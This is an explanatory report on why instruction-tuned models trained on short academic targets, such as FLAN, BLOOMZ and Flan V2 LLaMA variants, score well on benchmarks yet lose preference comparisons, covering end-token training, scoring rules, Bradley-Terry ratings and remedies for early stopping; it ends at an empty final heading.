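# Why instruction-tuned models that score well on benchmarks can still be disliked by human raters

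## Two ways of scoring a model's answers

A language model is a program that continues text, and most people use one as a chat assistant. Researchers grade its answers in two main ways. A benchmark runs the model on a fixed set of test items and counts how many it gets right under a set rule. A preference test shows people two answers to the same request and records which one they choose. A model trained to score higher on benchmarks can still do worse than other models in preference tests, partly because of the length of its answers.

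Suppose a school science question asks which season the Northern Hemisphere is having when it tilts directly toward the Sun. One model answers "summer". Another writes a paragraph that names summer, explains that the tilt lengthens the day and brings the Sun higher in the sky, and adds that the Southern Hemisphere is having winter. Both are correct. A scoring rule that only checks for the right option gives each answer one point. A stricter rule that requires the whole output to match the string "summer" passes only the first. A person who wanted to understand the seasons would probably choose the paragraph, though someone filling in a quiz might not.

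### From pretraining to instruction tuning

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. This trains the model to continue text, not to follow instructions in it. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a Google model with 137 billion parameters, pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens. When asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, the model continued in English with "The dog runs after the cat".

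A pretrained model may also fail to end its answers. The software stops generating text when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same pretrained NVIDIA model into a chat assistant. The model did not end its answers because pretraining had never covered the token that ends a turn, so every agent had to teach it to stop.

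Instruction tuning is further training of a pretrained model on pairs of instructions and desired answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) computes the training error only on the answer's tokens, including the marker that ends it. The pairs therefore teach the model when to stop as well as what to write, which is how some tuned models learn to stop early.

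Writing thousands of such pairs from scratch takes a lot of work, so Wei and colleagues converted existing material. They took 62 academic language datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, trained the 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture, and named the result FLAN. The season question, which comes from one of these datasets, becomes an instruction made up of the question, the word OPTIONS, and the choices fall, winter, spring, and summer. The target, the text the model should learn to produce, is only "summer". The target for an item about Canadian citizenship is "no", and for a trivia question about a London street sweeper it is "pearly kings and queens".

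FLAN-style tuning is instruction tuning on existing academic datasets rewritten as instructions, with mostly short target answers. Later versions are more mixed. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre and Roberts, 2023) describes the Flan 2022 collection, which merges several earlier collections and adds dialogue, programming and reasoning tasks, some of which ask for an explanation along with the answer.

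Instruction tuning improves benchmark scores. Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on types of task they had kept out of its training. It beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples. Longpre and Roberts report that their collection outperformed comparable public ones by more than 3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and by 8% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

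### How benchmarks count an answer as right

The simplest rule is exact match. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) uses a version that strips articles and punctuation from the output, then checks whether the rest is identical to the reference answer. "Summer." passes, but the paragraph fails. The paper also reports answer recall, a looser measure that requires only that the reference answer appear somewhere in the output. Both answers pass, but so would a confused paragraph that mentioned all four seasons.

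*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) lists the well-known faults of exact match. One is that a correct answer counts as wrong if it has more detail than the reference, which hurts models that give longer answers. Sometimes the mismatch is trivial, as in *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, where models lost points for writing "the entire limb" when the key had "entire_limb".

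For longer outputs, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, the scoring software usually has to find the final answer first, and the rule it uses can greatly affect the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored the same 1,319 outputs on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each output gave 90.37% correct, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases like "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

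There are two ways to score a multiple-choice test. In the first, the model writes its choice and software reads the letter. In the second, the model writes nothing, and software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The second method treats terse and chatty models equally because neither writes any prose to score, but its results can depend heavily on the set-up. When Verma ran one model on MMLU, three sensible set-ups scored between 75.2% and 77.2%. A fourth, which looked for the answer letter at the first position of a chat-formatted reply, scored 21.1%, about what guessing would give.

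Some benchmarks also require answers in a set format. Huang and colleagues' evaluation on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, required a final line of the form "Answer: X". One of their ten models left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, far below what guessing would achieve. Strong models also lose points over formatting. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which uses problems from the linguistics olympiad, found that light clean-up of the output raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1. A length limit can also cut an answer off before it is complete. The model in Verma's GSM8K experiments scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

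Careful scoring removes most of these accidents, but the benchmark still scores only the final answer. An explanation earns no points of its own, though working through the steps may make the final answer right more often.

### How raters express a preference

Many requests, such as those for advice or a short story, have no reference answer to match, so researchers ask people to judge the answers, and they do this in several ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had hired labelers rate the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7. Wang and colleagues asked raters to say yes or no to whether each answer was acceptable on its own. An acceptable answer met the request, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself.

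The one-word answer "summer" easily meets that standard, but it could still lose a comparison with another answer. Wang and colleagues collected these comparisons separately. Raters saw two answers and said which was more helpful on a five-way scale, from one being clearly better, through a tie, to the other being clearly better. A model can therefore have a high rate of acceptable answers and still often lose to other models in comparisons.

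Pairwise preference, a rater's choice between two answers to the same request, has become the standard form. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose this method because it is hard to set a consistent grading standard for so many different users, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like better. The drawback is that a vote doesn't record the rater's reason. A rater might choose the paragraph about summer for its explanation, its length, or the impression of effort. Votes are also noisy. The labelers who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

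Adding up the votes gives a win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins against a stated opponent. The opponent is essential, since the same model can win most of its comparisons with a weak rival and few with a strong one. To put many models on one scale, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which (as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts) Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each model a single rating $R$, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess:

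$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose model A leads model B by 100 points. The exponent is $-100/400 = -0.25$, and $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.562, so A should win $1/1.562$, or about 64%, of the votes between them. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating doesn't change them. In practice, researchers start with the votes and solve for the ratings that fit them best. Huang and colleagues count a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side.

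*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies two assumptions behind the ratings, that the comparisons are an unbiased sample and that a chain of match-ups connects every model to every other. A single rating per model also hides any differences in how it does on different kinds of request. A terse model might win on quick factual questions and lose on advice, and its rating would then depend partly on which kind of question visitors happened to ask.

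### Language models as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues describe three versions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The judge can pick the better of two answers, grade one answer alone, or grade it with a reference solution. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But when they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, so they counted a win only if an answer won in both positions.

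Judges have improved since, though unevenly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured agreement on a set of hard comparisons, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o reached 0.309, GPT-5.4 reached 0.606 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875. Much of the evidence on FLAN-style models dates from 2023 and relies on GPT-4.

AlpacaEval is the most important LLM-judged test for that evidence. It has 805 instructions from five earlier evaluation sets. For each instruction, the judge receives the tested model's answer and a fixed baseline model's answer in random order, and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so a model compared with itself would score 50%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure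 and adds an adjustment for answer length.

The baseline model has changed over time, so win rates from different versions are not comparable. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's Davinci-003 as the baseline, and a 13-billion-parameter model tuned on the Alpaca dataset had a win rate of 21.9% against it. Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, and reported a win rate of 2.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. The second model is smaller, but the stronger baseline probably accounts for most of the drop.

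AlpacaEval's win rates come from a model's judgments, with no human votes, so whether people would agree is a separate empirical question. There is decent evidence that they would in aggregate. Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between AlpacaEval's ordering of models and Chatbot Arena's. But they measured it on 38 models that had entered the Arena, so it is probably a weaker guide to models whose answers look very unlike a chat assistant's.

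### What "disliked" means

Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated FLAN-style models at least as highly as untuned ones. They tuned the largest GPT-3 on the FLAN data and, separately, on T0, a similar academic collection, using about a million examples each time. Labelers then rated the models' answers to the kind of requests OpenAI's customers send. On the 1–7 scale, both models scored above plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt before each request.

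Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model in 78% of comparisons (±4 points), a gap of about 220 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on different material, answers that people wrote and ranked. In this report, "disliked" means that a model loses comparisons with other tuned models, even though its own tuning has made it better than the pretrained model it started from.

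Short answers may explain why a FLAN-style model loses such a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that the training datasets cover too narrow a range of tasks. Classification and question answering, which dominate academic datasets, made up only about 18% of what their customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Both problems come from the same datasets, and we cannot tell from a win rate alone which one caused a loss.

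## How training on academic tasks teaches brevity

Instruction tuning teaches a model when to stop as well as what to write. Answers in academic datasets are often only a word or a phrase, so a model tuned on them often gives answers that short even when the user needs more.

### How a model learns to stop

In the season example, the target is "summer" followed by the end-of-sequence token. Suppose for simplicity that "summer" is a single token. The model reads the instruction and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the answer. It then reads the instruction plus the correct word "summer", whatever it had predicted, and gives every token a probability of coming second. The training error, or loss, is

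$$L = -\log p(\text{summer} \mid \text{instruction}) - \log p(\text{end} \mid \text{instruction, summer})$$

If the model gives the end token a probability of 1% at the second step, that step adds 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.1 if the probability is 90%. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, so it raises the probability of ending the answer at that step. If the target had continued with "because", training would have raised the probability of "because" instead, leaving less for the end token.

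The loss is computed only on the answer, so long instructions don't train a model to write long answers. Of the twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues tested, Flan V2 (a sample of the Flan 2022 collection) has the longest instructions, averaging 355.7 tokens, but its answers are among the shortest.

Each training answer contains one example of stopping and many of continuing, and longer answers contain more examples of continuing. A crude model could ignore the request and its own text so far, and end its answer with the same probability $h$ after every token. The chance that its answer is exactly $n$ tokens long is $(1-h)^{n-1}h$, and its mean answer length is $1/h$. Its loss is lowest when $1/h$ equals the mean length of the training answers, so it learns to reproduce that average.

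### How long the target answers are

Wang and colleagues list the mean answer length for each dataset. The last column below gives the stopping probability that the crude model would learn from that dataset.

| Dataset | Who or what wrote the answers | Mean answer length | Implied stopping chance per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | Existing academic datasets | 31.2 | 3.2% |
| SuperNI | Existing academic datasets | 38.7 | 2.6% |
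| Alpaca | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 64.6 | 1.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 0.6% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced volunteers | 212.5 | 0.5% |
| ShareGPT | Chat models, in conversations that users shared | 357.8 | 0.3% |

Their table gives no unit, but the lengths are almost certainly in tokens, because elsewhere they attribute ShareGPT's good results partly to the high average number of tokens in its answers. Characters are implausible, since 357.8 characters is only about 60 words, much less than a typical chatbot answer.

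The 3.2% chance of stopping applies after every token. At that rate, only about 4% of answers would run past 100 tokens, or roughly a paragraph, compared with about 76% at ShareGPT's rate.

Short answers also occur outside academic data. Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, two datasets generated by older OpenAI models, average 29.3 and 23.6 tokens, even less than Flan V2. Answers to the same instructions can also differ in length. GPT4-Alpaca pairs Alpaca's instructions with new answers from GPT-4 that are two and a half times as long. For the original FLAN, Wei and colleagues set a maximum target length of 256 tokens, well below ShareGPT's average.

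### Why the habit spreads to other requests

A real model's chance of stopping varies with context. The model almost never stops in the middle of a word, and it can learn that a request for a summary needs a longer answer than a yes-or-no question does. In principle, a model trained on short targets could learn to stop once it has met the request, which would be harmless.

But another rule, stopping after the first thing that could count as an answer, fits the same data about as well. In most academic datasets the two rules agree, because the target ends right after the label or name. They lead to different responses to requests for advice or an explanation, which are rare in the training data. In a theoretical discussion, *REFA* (2024) similarly argues that a model trained mostly on short examples can learn early stopping as a shortcut.

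Experiments that change only the training on the end token give firmer evidence that this token is what matters. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a round of further pretraining that improved scores on nearly every benchmark but cut the score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, by almost half. The model often produced the right answer and then kept writing, because the training code had left the end token out of the loss. Putting the token back in the loss, with the same data, raised the BBH score from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the extra training.

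Padding in the training data can also teach a model to stop too soon. *BackPlay* (2026) describes this problem in diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of an answer in a flexible order instead of from left to right. These models are usually trained on answers padded to a fixed length with end tokens. When most answers are much shorter than that length, the training data contains so many end tokens that the model predicts them almost everywhere and cuts its answers off. Training on only the first 16 end tokens after each answer solved the problem.

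Models can also learn to give long answers from their training data. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on OpenR1-15K, a dataset of long worked reasoning, led to answers that closely matched the dataset's in length and style. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tuned a model on simplified versions of a dataset's answers. The model gave shorter replies and, in their examples, made up fewer facts.

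The length of a model's answers only loosely matches the length of those it was trained on, though. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) compared models trained on two sets of 1,000 examples. The answers in one set were more than twice as long as those in the other, but the models wrote answers of similar length.

*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) reports an attempt to shorten the answers of Phi-3-mini, a small model that wrote at length, by tuning it on human-written answers. Its replies instead became about 25% longer relative to the human answers. The paper suggests that the tuning was too small to undo what the model had already learned, or that it disrupted the model's ability to stop. The tuning method, LoRA, may also have contributed. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and Ghosh and colleagues found that it mostly changes how sentences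 begin, while full fine-tuning changes the text throughout. FLAN-style tuning usually updates all the weights on a very large number of short answers, so it pushes a model toward brevity much more strongly.

### The BLOOMZ and mT0 study

Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the clearest early account of the problem in academic-task tuning in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*. They tuned two families of multilingual models, BLOOM (up to 176 billion parameters) and mT5 (up to 13 billion), to produce BLOOMZ and mT0. Their main training mixture covered 46 languages, and most of its tasks were single sentences.

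Dividing each token's loss by the length of its target probably made the brevity worse. The researchers did this because the targets ranged from one token to hundreds, and they wanted a multiple-choice question to count as much as a translation.

Suppose half the targets are 2 tokens long and half are 100, counting the end token. Without the division, end tokens are 2 out of every 102 tokens, so the crude model with a constant stopping chance would learn a chance of about 2%. With the division, the end token carries half the weight of a short example and a hundredth of the weight of a long one. The model would then learn the average of the two, 25.5%, which implies a mean length of about four tokens instead of 51. The effect should be much smaller in a real model, which uses context.

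During tuning, accuracy on understanding tasks kept rising, while scores on generation tasks (translation and summarization) jumped at first and then fell. The researchers scored the understanding tests by the probability the model assigned to each answer option. The model never had to end an answer, so these tests could not have revealed a problem with when it stops writing.

HumanEval is a set of 164 problems in which a model completes a Python function from a description and software tests the result. The largest BLOOM solved 15.52% of the problems with one attempt per problem (pass@1), and BLOOMZ solved 12.06%. With 100 attempts per problem, they solved 55.45% and 48.44%.

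BLOOMZ's programs were also shorter, averaging 144 characters to BLOOM's 247 in the paper's appendix, or about 42% fewer. The main text gives the reduction as 70%, which seems to be a slip, since that is roughly how much longer BLOOM's programs were. Much of the difference may have been comments, which fell from 0.69 per program to 0.04.

The code examples in the tuning data averaged 531 characters, so BLOOMZ more likely learned its brevity from the short tasks in the rest of the mixture. It is less clear whether the brevity caused the lower score, because a short program can be correct. In the one pair of solutions the paper prints, BLOOM's loop and BLOOMZ's single line both work. The smaller models' pass@1 scores stayed about level or improved after tuning. A version of the largest model tuned on English data without code examples solved only 6.13%, which suggests that it had also lost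 some coding skill.

#### Translation and the BLEU score

The translation results link the damage to length much more directly. The researchers tuned a BLOOMZ model with 7.1 billion parameters on 13 billion tokens and had it translate long legal texts between English and French. Its translations averaged 122 characters, compared with 1,965 for the reference translations, and its BLEU score was 0.00.

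BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. In its usual form, on a scale from 0 to 100, it is

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right) \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of single words in the output that also appear in the reference, $p_2$ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. Each word or sequence counts as a match at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The lengths of the output and the reference are $c$ and $r$. The middle factor is a brevity penalty, which applies only when the output is shorter than the reference.

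If we use characters as a rough substitute for words, a 122-character output and a 1,965-character reference give an $r/c$ of about 16 and a penalty of about 0.0000003. Even a flawless translation of the first 122 characters would have scored 0.00, so we can infer from the score that the model stopped early, but not how well it could translate.

#### The remedies

Muennighoff and colleagues tried four changes to this model:

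| Change | BLEU | Mean output length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 122 |
| End the tuning early, at 6 billion tokens | 0.00 | 155 |
| Give long targets more weight | 0.06 | 364 |
| Add tasks with long targets | 0.06 | 136 |
| Block the end token for the first 768 tokens | 9.05 | 3,072 |

Ending the tuning early means the model trains on fewer short answers. The researchers also stopped dividing the loss by target length, to give long targets more weight. The added tasks, such as writing a whole news article from its title, made up 10% of the training data. All three changes made the answers somewhat longer, but the answers were still much shorter than the references. Removing the division had the largest effect, roughly tripling the length, but it lowered accuracy on the understanding tasks by 10%, so the researchers left it out of the final models.

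The last change involves no training at all. At each step, the software sets the end token's probability to zero and scales up the others to fill the gap:

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(\text{end})}$$

If the model gives 90% to the end token and 6% to "because", then "because" rises to 60%. The order of the remaining options stays the same. After 768 tokens, the software lets the model end its answer in the usual way. (The reported length of 3,072 characters is exactly four per token, so the researchers may have calculated it from the 768-token minimum instead of measuring it.)

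The final models combined early stopping with the added long tasks, and the researchers advised users to set a minimum length for long outputs.

Part of the nine-point gain came from longer outputs avoiding the brevity penalty. Length alone could not have produced the gain, because BLEU also requires matching sequences of up to four words, so random French words would still score close to zero. The model must have been able to translate much more of each text than it had been translating. Its translations were still poor, since 9.05 is a low score for English and French, though the minimum length may account for some of that. The forced outputs were more than 50% longer than the references, and the extra text lowers the share of matching sequences.

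### Three reasons for a short answer

BLOOMZ stopped translating although it could have continued. A short answer like this may look the same as one from a model that has nothing useful to add or has been asked to be brief.

mT0 on HumanEval is a case of real inability. Its pretraining included no code, and although the tuning data did include some, no version of mT0 solved a single problem. Blocking the end token would presumably have given longer programs that still failed. The 13-billion-parameter mT0 also had trouble with prose. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for an explanation and the model replies with a question.

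A model that is brief because the prompt asked for brevity will usually write more if the prompt changes. Zhao and colleagues told a model based on Mistral-7B to "answer in as few words as possible", and its answers got shorter. Other Mistral-based models wrote more when the prompt asked for a set number of paragraphs. But none of the prompts worked on models based on Llama-2-7B. A model that stays terse when a user asks for more may therefore still be able to write more.

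Developers can also train models to be brief on purpose. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) does this for models that answer clinical questions. It sets a token budget and adds a term to the loss that raises the end token's probability at every position beyond the budget. Penalizing the token count directly doesn't work in this kind of training, because a tiny change in the model's weights doesn't change the count, so the penalty gives no direction for improvement. FLAN-style tuning has a similar effect on the end token, but without anyone choosing a length to suit the user's request.

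Setting a minimum answer length can show whether a model is unable to write good longer answers or just stops early, because it changes when the model may stop without changing its weights. If the extra text is good, the model already had the ability, but poor extra text is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues blocked the end token for the first 150 tokens in two models that normally gave fairly short answers. Their answers became about as long as those of a model tuned on long answers, but two LLM judges still clearly preferred that model's answers.

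Enforcing a minimum length may work less well for requests for advice than for translation because of how the answers begin. A model tuned on short answers tends to give its result in the first few words, and the software then makes it continue past the point where its training answers would have ended. In translation, the model can still take the next sentence from the source text. After a one-line reply to a request for advice, it has no such guide and may repeat itself or drift off the subject. Enforcing a minimum length doesn't show the model how long answers open and develop, as tuning on them does.

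## The gap in FLAN-style models

Most of the evidence that raters dislike FLAN-style models comes from two studies. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had people compare such models with InstructGPT, but gave no benchmark scores for them. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang et al., 2023) reports both benchmark scores and preference tests for the same models, but GPT-4 supplied most of the preferences. The models in both studies are several generations older than those of 2026, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models.

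### InstructGPT against FLAN and T0

Ouyang and colleagues gave their FLAN and T0 models a fair chance by trying two training set-ups for each and using a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers labelers would prefer) to pick the best version. On the FLAN data the reward model's scores stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so longer training would probably not have helped.

InstructGPT still won 79% of its comparisons with the T0 model, about the same as its 78% against the FLAN model. These figures combine the effects of two advantages, better-suited training data and further training on human preferences. Another OpenAI model, called SFT for supervised fine-tuning, had only the better data. Ouyang and colleagues made it by ordinary instruction tuning on about 13,000 prompts with answers that labelers wrote. The FLAN model won 29.8% of its comparisons with SFT, and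 the T0 model won 26.8%. The labelers' answers therefore improved a model's ratings more than about 900,000 academic examples did, and much of the gap existed before any preference training.

The test somewhat favored OpenAI's own models. The requests came from customers using earlier versions of InstructGPT, and the labelers who compared the answers had also produced its training data. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of that data, preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The first group's taste is therefore unlikely to explain the preference, but the requests were still the kind InstructGPT had trained on.

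The mismatch between academic tasks and real use, which Ouyang and colleagues blamed for the result, arises because academic datasets favor tasks that software can score. Their full breakdown of customers' requests shows how different real use was:

| Type of request | Share of customers' requests |
|---|---|
| Open-ended generation | 45.6% |
| Question answering from general knowledge | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
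| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from supplied material | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Ouyang and colleagues' other explanation is that inputs in public datasets are not varied enough. Their sample requests, modeled on real ones, include listing five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career and writing a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Learning to label the sentiment of film reviews is poor preparation for either task.

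Neither explanation mentions length, and Ouyang and colleagues report no answer lengths for any model. The FLAN model may have lost partly because its answers were terse, but their data aren't enough to confirm this.

Answers in SFT's training data averaged 38 tokens for prompts that labelers made up and 88 for prompts from customers. The overall average was about 43, not far above the averages for academic collections, so SFT beat the FLAN model without especially long training answers. The difference between the two groups of prompts may matter, though. Many of the labelers' prompts included worked examples of a task, such as labeling the sentiment of a tweet, where a one-word answer is right. SFT trained on both groups and may have learned to fit the length of an answer to the request.

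OpenAI's guidelines for labelers also listed avoiding long or rambling answers as part of being helpful. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help, and a bare label would often fail that test. Guidelines like these may weaken labelers' preference for longer answers without removing it, so they don't rule it out as a cause.

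### What preference training did to benchmark scores

Preference training had a cost of its own, because it lowered scores on several public language datasets. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These are the scores for the largest models with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | After preference training | Same, with pretraining text mixed in |
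|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues (% correct) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

F1 measures how far the words of the output overlap with those of the reference answer. If the output has $a$ words, the reference has $b$, and they share $m$, then

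$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". The output "People aged 25 to 44 came second" is correct but scores only 0.6 out of 1. A model that had learned to answer in full sentences would therefore score lower even if it were just as capable.

Wordiness probably explains only part of the damage. The score also fell on HellaSwag, which involves no writing, since software picks the ending to which the model gives the highest average probability per token. On SQuAD, the drop was nearly as large (from 69.75 to 51.95) when the prompt included worked examples of the short format. DROP looks more like a format problem. SFT, which had no preference training, had already fallen to 15.79 without worked examples, but it matched GPT-3 with them.

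The remedy was to keep training the model on pretraining text at the same time. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi$ is the probability the model in training assigns to a text. The $\beta$ term penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, a model tuned on the labelers' answers. The last term rewards it for predicting pretraining text $z$. Ouyang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining examples as practice answers, which doubled the training time.

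This recovered much of the loss on SQuAD and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little effect on labelers' preferences. A stronger penalty for drifting worked less well. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to a hundred times its usual value did not restore the scores and greatly reduced the reward.

None of this shows how the FLAN and T0 models did on the same datasets. Wei and colleagues reported benchmark gains for FLAN using a different base model. Those gains included beating GPT-3 on 10 datasets even when GPT-3 had worked examples.

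### One base model, twelve datasets

Wang and colleagues made the missing comparison by tuning a separate copy of LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model, on each of twelve datasets and two mixtures, all in the same chat format. They cut Flan V2 to 100,000 examples to keep it similar in size to the others. The table lists results for the 13-billion-parameter models in order of win rate against Davinci-003, with GPT-4 as judge. GSM is a 200-problem sample of GSM8K, TyDi QA tests reading comprehension in 11 languages, and the coding column is the share of HumanEval problems solved within ten attempts. The "Mean" column is the plain average of the five benchmark scores.

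| Tuned on | MMLU | GSM | BBH | TyDi QA | Coding | Mean | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 33.6 | – |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 35.1 | 3.2% |
| SuperNI | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 24.3 | 4.2% |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 25.2 | 5.0% |
| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 6.0% |
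| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 30.6 | 8.4% |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 13.7% |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 15.8% |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 21.9% |
| Baize | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 21.9% |
| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 40.1 | 35.0% |
| Human + GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 56.5% |
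| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 58.1% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 32.5 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 70.5% |

The Flan V2 model has the best MMLU score but the worst win rate. The ShareGPT model scores only 1.3 points lower on MMLU, and its win rate is 67 points higher.

The contrast is less clear on benchmarks other than MMLU, where Flan V2 did not always lead. Tuning on Flan V2 cut the coding score from 28.6 to 16.8, while tuning on ShareGPT raised it to 34.1. ShareGPT was also better at mathematics, but Flan V2 was far better on TyDi QA. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the Flan V2 model scored only slightly lower than the ShareGPT model, but it lost the preference comparison by a very large margin.

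CoT, the part of the Flan collection in which people wrote out the reasoning behind each answer, is arguably a better example of high benchmark scores with a low win rate. Training on it gave the best benchmark mean of any single dataset, but the resulting model won only 6% of its comparisons. The model trained on GPT4-Alpaca had a slightly lower benchmark mean than the untuned model and won 63%.

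Academic tuning can also damage a model's reasoning. The SuperNI model's BBH score fell from 39.3 to 4.5 on prompts with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that models lose this ability when trained on data with little such reasoning. Their results for LLaMA with 7 billion parameters fit this explanation. Tuning on SuperNI raised the BBH score from 32.2 to 37.4 with direct-answer prompts, but cut it from 33.0 to 3.3 with step-by-step prompts. At 13 billion parameters, the direct-answer score also fell, to 9.4, so something else must have gone wrong there too.

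The safety tests suggest that the Flan V2 model's answers also had worse content. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Flan V2 and ShareGPT models both gave informative answers 91.2% of the time, but 68.5% of the ShareGPT model's answers were true, compared with 42.1% of the Flan V2 model's. On prompts designed to draw out hateful text, a classifier flagged 61.4% of the Flan V2 model's outputs and 2.5% of the ShareGPT model's.

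The win rates of Flan V2 and ShareGPT against Davinci-003 imply a gap of about 740 points between them on the Bradley–Terry scale, more than three times the gap between InstructGPT and OpenAI's FLAN model. But estimates made through a shared opponent are rough. If we estimate the InstructGPT gap through SFT, which InstructGPT beat in 73.4% of comparisons, InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but labelers preferred it 78% of the time.

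### Unique tokens and win rates

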